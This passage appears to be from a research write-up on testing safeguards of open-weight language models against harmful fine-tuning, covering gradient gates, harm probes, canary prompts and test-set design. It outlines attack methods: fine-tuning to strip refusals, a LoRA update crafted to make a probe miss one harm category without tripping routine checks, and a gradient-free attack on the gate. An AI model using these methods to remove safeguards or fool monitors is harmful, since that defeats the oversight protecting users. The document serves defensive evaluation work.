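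Choosing between gates on a test set also biases the result, even if no part of any gate was computed from that set. Suppose a provider builds ten versions of a gate, each of which truly blocks 95% of harmful examples, tests them all on the same 100 harmful samples and releases the one with the best score. Each version has a 12% chance of scoring 98% or more. If the ten results were independent, the chance that at least one version did so would be 72%. Results on shared samples tend to be correlated, so the real chance would be smaller, but the best score would still tend to overstate how well the chosen gate works. The provider needs fresh samples to measure that gate's performance.

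### A test in five steps

1. Gather harmful and harmless samples from several sources. Label each with its source and, if harmful, its category of harm. Group near-duplicates so that each group stays together.
2. Divide the groups into a build set, a calibration set, a test set and a set of attack examples for harmful fine-tuning. Draw part of the last two at random from the same pool as the rest, and reserve at least one whole category and one whole source for them.
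3. Build the detector and set the threshold without looking at the test set. Write down the threshold, the planned training runs and the results that would count as failure.
4. Test the model as it will be released. Then fine-tune copies of it, some on harmless data at several learning rates and some on the attack examples.
5. At several checkpoints in each run, measure the harmful block rate, the safe pass rate, attack success and general ability, always with the original threshold.

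Shire and Kim handled near-duplicates this way in their second phase, putting each cluster of similar prompts entirely into one set. A different check missed the overlap between their test prompts and HH-harmless. Before training, they removed 7,598 examples whose prompt matched a stored one word for word, but they searched only the prompt field, not the other user messages in each conversation. A broader match, which they regard as an upper bound, found up to 10% of the harmless test and calibration prompts in the HH-harmless training data after 400 steps, compared with less than 1% for the other two datasets. Text matching also misses paraphrases.

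Writing down expectations in advance makes it harder to explain away a bad result. Shire and Kim logged 107 predictions, of which 69 held and 24 failed outright. In at least 16 of the 24 failures, they had predicted a larger effect than the data showed, so the log also shows a tendency to overestimate effects. Its dates come from their own repository, not a public registry, so outsiders have to take them partly on trust.

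*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* recommends testing a range of learning rates, from one too low for the model to learn anything to one high enough to ruin it. A single rate isn't enough, because the gate's same frozen threshold blocked every harmful reference sample at two learning rates and none at a third. The tests should also measure general ability, because a ruined model gives few harmful answers only because it gives few coherent ones, and could be mistaken for a well-defended model.

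Testing only at the end of training can miss the worst point, which in Shire and Kim's fine-tunes came at the first checkpoint. *TamperTest*, a framework for testing open-weight models, records safety and general ability throughout fine-tuning. It also computes a single number for ranking models, the tamper resistance integral, but a provider also needs to know when the protection failed.

### What the experiments have covered

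The next table shows Huang and colleagues' measurements of the gate with a frozen threshold. For the first two result columns, the rows describe the harmful examples they scored, and for the last column, the examples the attacker trained on.

| Harmful data | No training | Harmless training | Harmful training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered by the threshold | 100% blocked, by design | 100%, 100% and 0% blocked at three learning rates | attack success unchanged in six settings |
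| New, from the same source | scores mostly below those of safe samples; no block rate | missing | missing |
| New category of harm | missing | missing | missing |
| New source | missing | missing | missing |

All the block rates come from examples that the threshold covered from the start. It is also unclear whether the training data in the middle column were entirely harmless. The longer Alpaca runs don't resolve any of these problems, because their threshold wasn't frozen.

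The easiest gap to fill is probably harmful training on new examples from the same source. Huang and colleagues used 1,000 harmful BeaverTails samples in their Alpaca runs, so they already had the data.

Researchers have tested probes more widely.

| Harmful data | No training | Harmless training or update | Harmful training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used to build the probe | not a fair test | missing | accuracy between 50% and 95% (Lee and colleagues) |
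| New, from the same source | 37% to 83% caught (Shire and Kim) | 37% to 90% caught (Shire and Kim) | balanced accuracy of 60% on average (Lee and colleagues) |
| New category of harm | missing | missing | missing |
| New source | 19% to 34% caught (Tsatsos) | false alarms only (Shire and Kim) | missing |

These figures show where evidence exists, but they can't be compared down a column because they come from different models, prompts and thresholds. None of the studies left a whole category of harm out of the probe's training and then checked whether the threshold caught it.

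Shire and Kim measured false alarms on a new source by scoring XSTest's 250 safe prompts with thresholds set on other collections. After an update, their probes flagged these prompts between 0.27 and 13.5 times as often as before. A test on familiar prompts can miss an increase on new ones. After the update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, the false-positive rate rose by only 3% on WildGuardMix, where the threshold had been set, but 2.4-fold on XSTest. The default system text changed along with the weights, so either could be the cause. The increase isn't always larger on a new source. For the Mistral base-to-chat update, it was 17-fold on Aegis, the calibration source, and 13.5-fold on XSTest.

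### Attack examples and test requests

The gate's block rate is measured on training examples and attack success on the model's answers to requests, so a good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on the other. The results of Lee and colleagues suggest that a gate can block 95% of new examples and still let through enough to remove a model's refusals. But thirty examples might also get through and do little damage because they are only mildly harmful.

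If an attacker trains a model on phishing examples and a tester then asks it for the same phishing emails, a harmful answer could be little more than recall. Requests from another source show whether the model has stopped refusing in general. Lee and colleagues trained on examples from PKU-SafeRLHF and tested on AdvBench, so the loss of refusals they found extended well beyond the training examples. But testing only on unrelated requests could miss an attack that teaches a model one narrow skill and leaves its other refusals intact.

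A tester therefore has to vary the training examples and the test requests separately. The attacker should train once on examples that the threshold covers and once on new ones. After each attack, the tester should try requests similar to the training examples as well as requests from elsewhere. Huang and colleagues' main attack uses only one of these four combinations, pairing covered examples with matching requests.

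Even with well-chosen requests, the result depends on how the tester scores the answers. Lee and colleagues checked each answer for typical refusal phrases and also had Llama Guard 3 rate it as safe or unsafe. The two methods disagreed on 9,653 of 91,090 answers. In 92% of the disagreements, the answer contained no refusal phrase but Llama Guard rated it safe.

When the researchers froze part of the model before the attack, the share of such answers rose from 7% to 30%, and two thirds of them contained an explicit legal or ethical warning. The freezing would look useless if only refusals were counted. The models had almost stopped refusing, however, which the safety rating alone would not show.

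### Canary prompts for each category

A probe can miss one category of harm even when its overall detection rate is high. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who produces a model update designed to make a probe miss one category. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 on Alpaca, then trained a very small LoRA adapter on top. The adapter lowered the probe's scores for prompts in one category by one or two standard deviations of the harmless scores, while other terms in the training objective kept the remaining scores and the model's normal output nearly unchanged. They repeated this for three categories, two shift sizes and five random seeds, producing 30 attacked models.

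They then ran the two routine checks on each model, one based on AUROC and one that estimates the false-positive rate from harmless prompts. A run succeeded if detection in the target category fell by at least 10 percentage points, stayed down after they reset the threshold, and set off neither check. The model's output and its score on 2,376 school science questions also had to stay close to those of the ordinary update. A category counted as lost if at least three of the five runs with the larger push succeeded.

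The attack succeeded on one of the three categories, in exactly three runs, which met the science condition by four questions, two questions and one question. A second category had two successful runs and missed a third only because the model got slightly too many science questions wrong. With a handful of different answers, the attack could have succeeded on zero or two categories. The result still shows that a probe can lose much of its ability to detect one kind of harm without either check flagging the loss.

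Neither check raised a flag. The estimated-rate check uses only harmless prompts, whose scores hardly changed. The AUROC check also uses harmful prompts, but it averages over all of them. If the target category makes up 10% of the harmful prompts and its own AUROC falls from 0.98 to 0.70, the overall AUROC falls by only 0.028, less than the 0.05 needed to raise a flag.

Labelled harmful prompts that the attacker doesn't know about can reveal the loss of detection. Shire and Kim set aside between 47 and 99 of these "canary" prompts for each category. After an update, they scored the prompts at the frozen threshold, calculated how far detection had fallen in each category, and raised a flag if the largest fall exceeded a limit. With the larger push, this test flagged all eight models in which the target category had lost detection at both the old and the re-set threshold, including the three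 that had passed the routine checks.

Shire and Kim designed the canary check after they had the attack's results, and no attacker tried to evade it. They report no false alarms in 603 comparisons without an attack, but that result was guaranteed because they had used the same comparisons to choose the canary's limit. A fair estimate of the canary's false-alarm rate would also need held-out samples, in this case ordinary updates that weren't used to set the limit. Preferably these would be of several kinds, since all the unattacked models here were fine-tuned on Alpaca.

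Canary sets of this size give only a rough measure of the damage. With 47 prompts, each one accounts for about two percentage points. The estimated loss was within a factor of 1.5 of the loss on the larger test set in only five of nine cases. The canaries also can't detect damage in a category they don't contain.

### Five checks for a defence

Lee and colleagues drew five checks from the defences that failed in their own experiments:

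1. Tell the attacker how the defence works. Both layer freezing and the repair of the attacked weights failed once the attacker knew about them.
2. Report the range in which the defence works. Freezing layers of Llama-3.1-8B still preserved refusals with ten harmful examples but had failed by 25.
3. Measure the effect on harmless requests. One repair brought refusals of harmful requests back to 98%, but the model then also refused 66% of harmless ones.
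4. Compare the defence with a simpler change of the same size. Against attackers who knew the defence, a method that projects the weight change onto directions linked to safety did no better than shrinking the whole change by the same amount.
5. Give the defender something to observe that warns of failure. Their own detector missed most of the failed repairs.

To apply the fourth check's comparison to the gate, someone could build the matrix *W* from random directions and set the threshold under the same strict policy, at the highest score in the reference set. That gate would also block every reference example, so an attacker who trained only on those examples would get no gradient through, and attack success would stay unchanged, as in Huang and colleagues' results. It would probably block most harmless examples too, so the value of the null space would show up in the safe pass rate and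 on new harmful examples. Huang and colleagues don't report such a control.

An attacker who was told about the gate might also try attacks that don't need a gradient, since the gate changes only the backward pass. They could alter the open weights slightly, run the harmful examples forward, keep the change if the loss falls, and repeat. This would be far slower than normal training, and nobody seems to have tried it against the gate. Huang and colleagues say their claims cover only ordinary supervised fine-tuning, not more general optimisation.

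### The standards of 2024

Much of this advice is older than the gate. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* set out four conditions in 2024:

- **Resistance:** harmful training doesn't make the model more harmful than the defender accepts.
- **Stability:** the defended model stays about as capable on harmless tasks as the original.
- **Generalization:** the defence also resists attacks with harmful examples that the defender never used.
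- **Trainability:** users can still teach the model harmless tasks in about the usual number of steps.

In its strong form, resistance requires

*f*(*M*ₜ, *D*) ≤ φ for every number of training steps *t*,

where *M*ₜ is the model after *t* steps on the harmful data *D*, *f* measures how harmful it is, and φ is the highest value that the defender accepts. The paper suggests using the original model's harmfulness before any attack as φ. It mentions a weaker standard, under which the defended model only has to end up less harmful than an undefended one, but doesn't count that as a real defence.

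Generalization replaces *D* with separate data *D*′, which can come from the same domain or a different one. The domains differ, for example, if the defender builds the defence on toxic text and the attacker trains on harmful questions and answers. Trainability is optional, since a model that can't learn anything new is still protected, but the paper includes it because people with harmless tasks would otherwise have a reason to remove the defence.

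Huang and colleagues' experiments cover stability and resistance on known data, but not generalization, and they cover trainability only through the safe pass rate. The 2024 paper also recommends adaptive attacks. For example, a defence whose guarantee assumes gradient methods might need to be tested against Newton's method, which also uses second derivatives. An attack that uses only forward passes would be a harder test for the gate, because Newton's method still needs derivatives from the backward pass.

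*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) uses "durability" to mean a safeguard's ability to withstand an adversary who modifies the model's weights. Based on several case studies, it cautions against relying too heavily on the safeguards of the time. In 2026, Zloczower and colleagues' longer attacks gave similar reason for caution about newer defences.

### Publishing the test set or keeping it private

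If a provider publishes its test set, others can check the labels, repeat the measurements and compare defences on the same prompts. But developers may then tune their detectors to those prompts, even unintentionally, and the prompts can end up in training data. The overlap between Shire and Kim's test prompts and HH-harmless was unplanned. An attacker can also read a public set and design an attack that doesn't change the scores on its prompts, so the canaries would miss it.

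Another risk is that harmful examples used to test a defence can also be used to train an attack. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* warns about this, especially when researchers publish the data with working attack code. It suggests keeping new datasets private, licensing them strictly, using data that are already public, or inventing harmless toy tasks that stand in for harmful ones. Lee and colleagues published their code and used public training data but withheld the models whose refusals they had removed.

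Shire and Kim published identifiers and hashes of their prompts (a hash is a short code computed from a text) but withheld the canary sets. Anyone with the original datasets can use the hashes to confirm which prompts went into which set, so the researchers didn't have to redistribute harmful text. The hashes don't keep the prompts secret, though, because an attacker can hash every prompt in the public datasets and look for matches. The canary prompts also come from public data, and the published code contains the rule for choosing them, so a company that wanted to rely on canaries would have to write its own.

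Keeping the test set secret gives less protection for the gate, because an attacker can already find out which examples get through and would learn little more from the provider's test examples. A private test set is still useful because it prevents the provider and other developers from gradually fitting their gates to it.

A provider could publish the procedure, the number of samples per source and category, and a few examples, and give the full test set to an outside evaluator. The evaluator would receive the finished gate and return only the results. If the gate failed and the provider adjusted the threshold in response, the next test would need new samples, because the results from the old ones would have influenced the new threshold.
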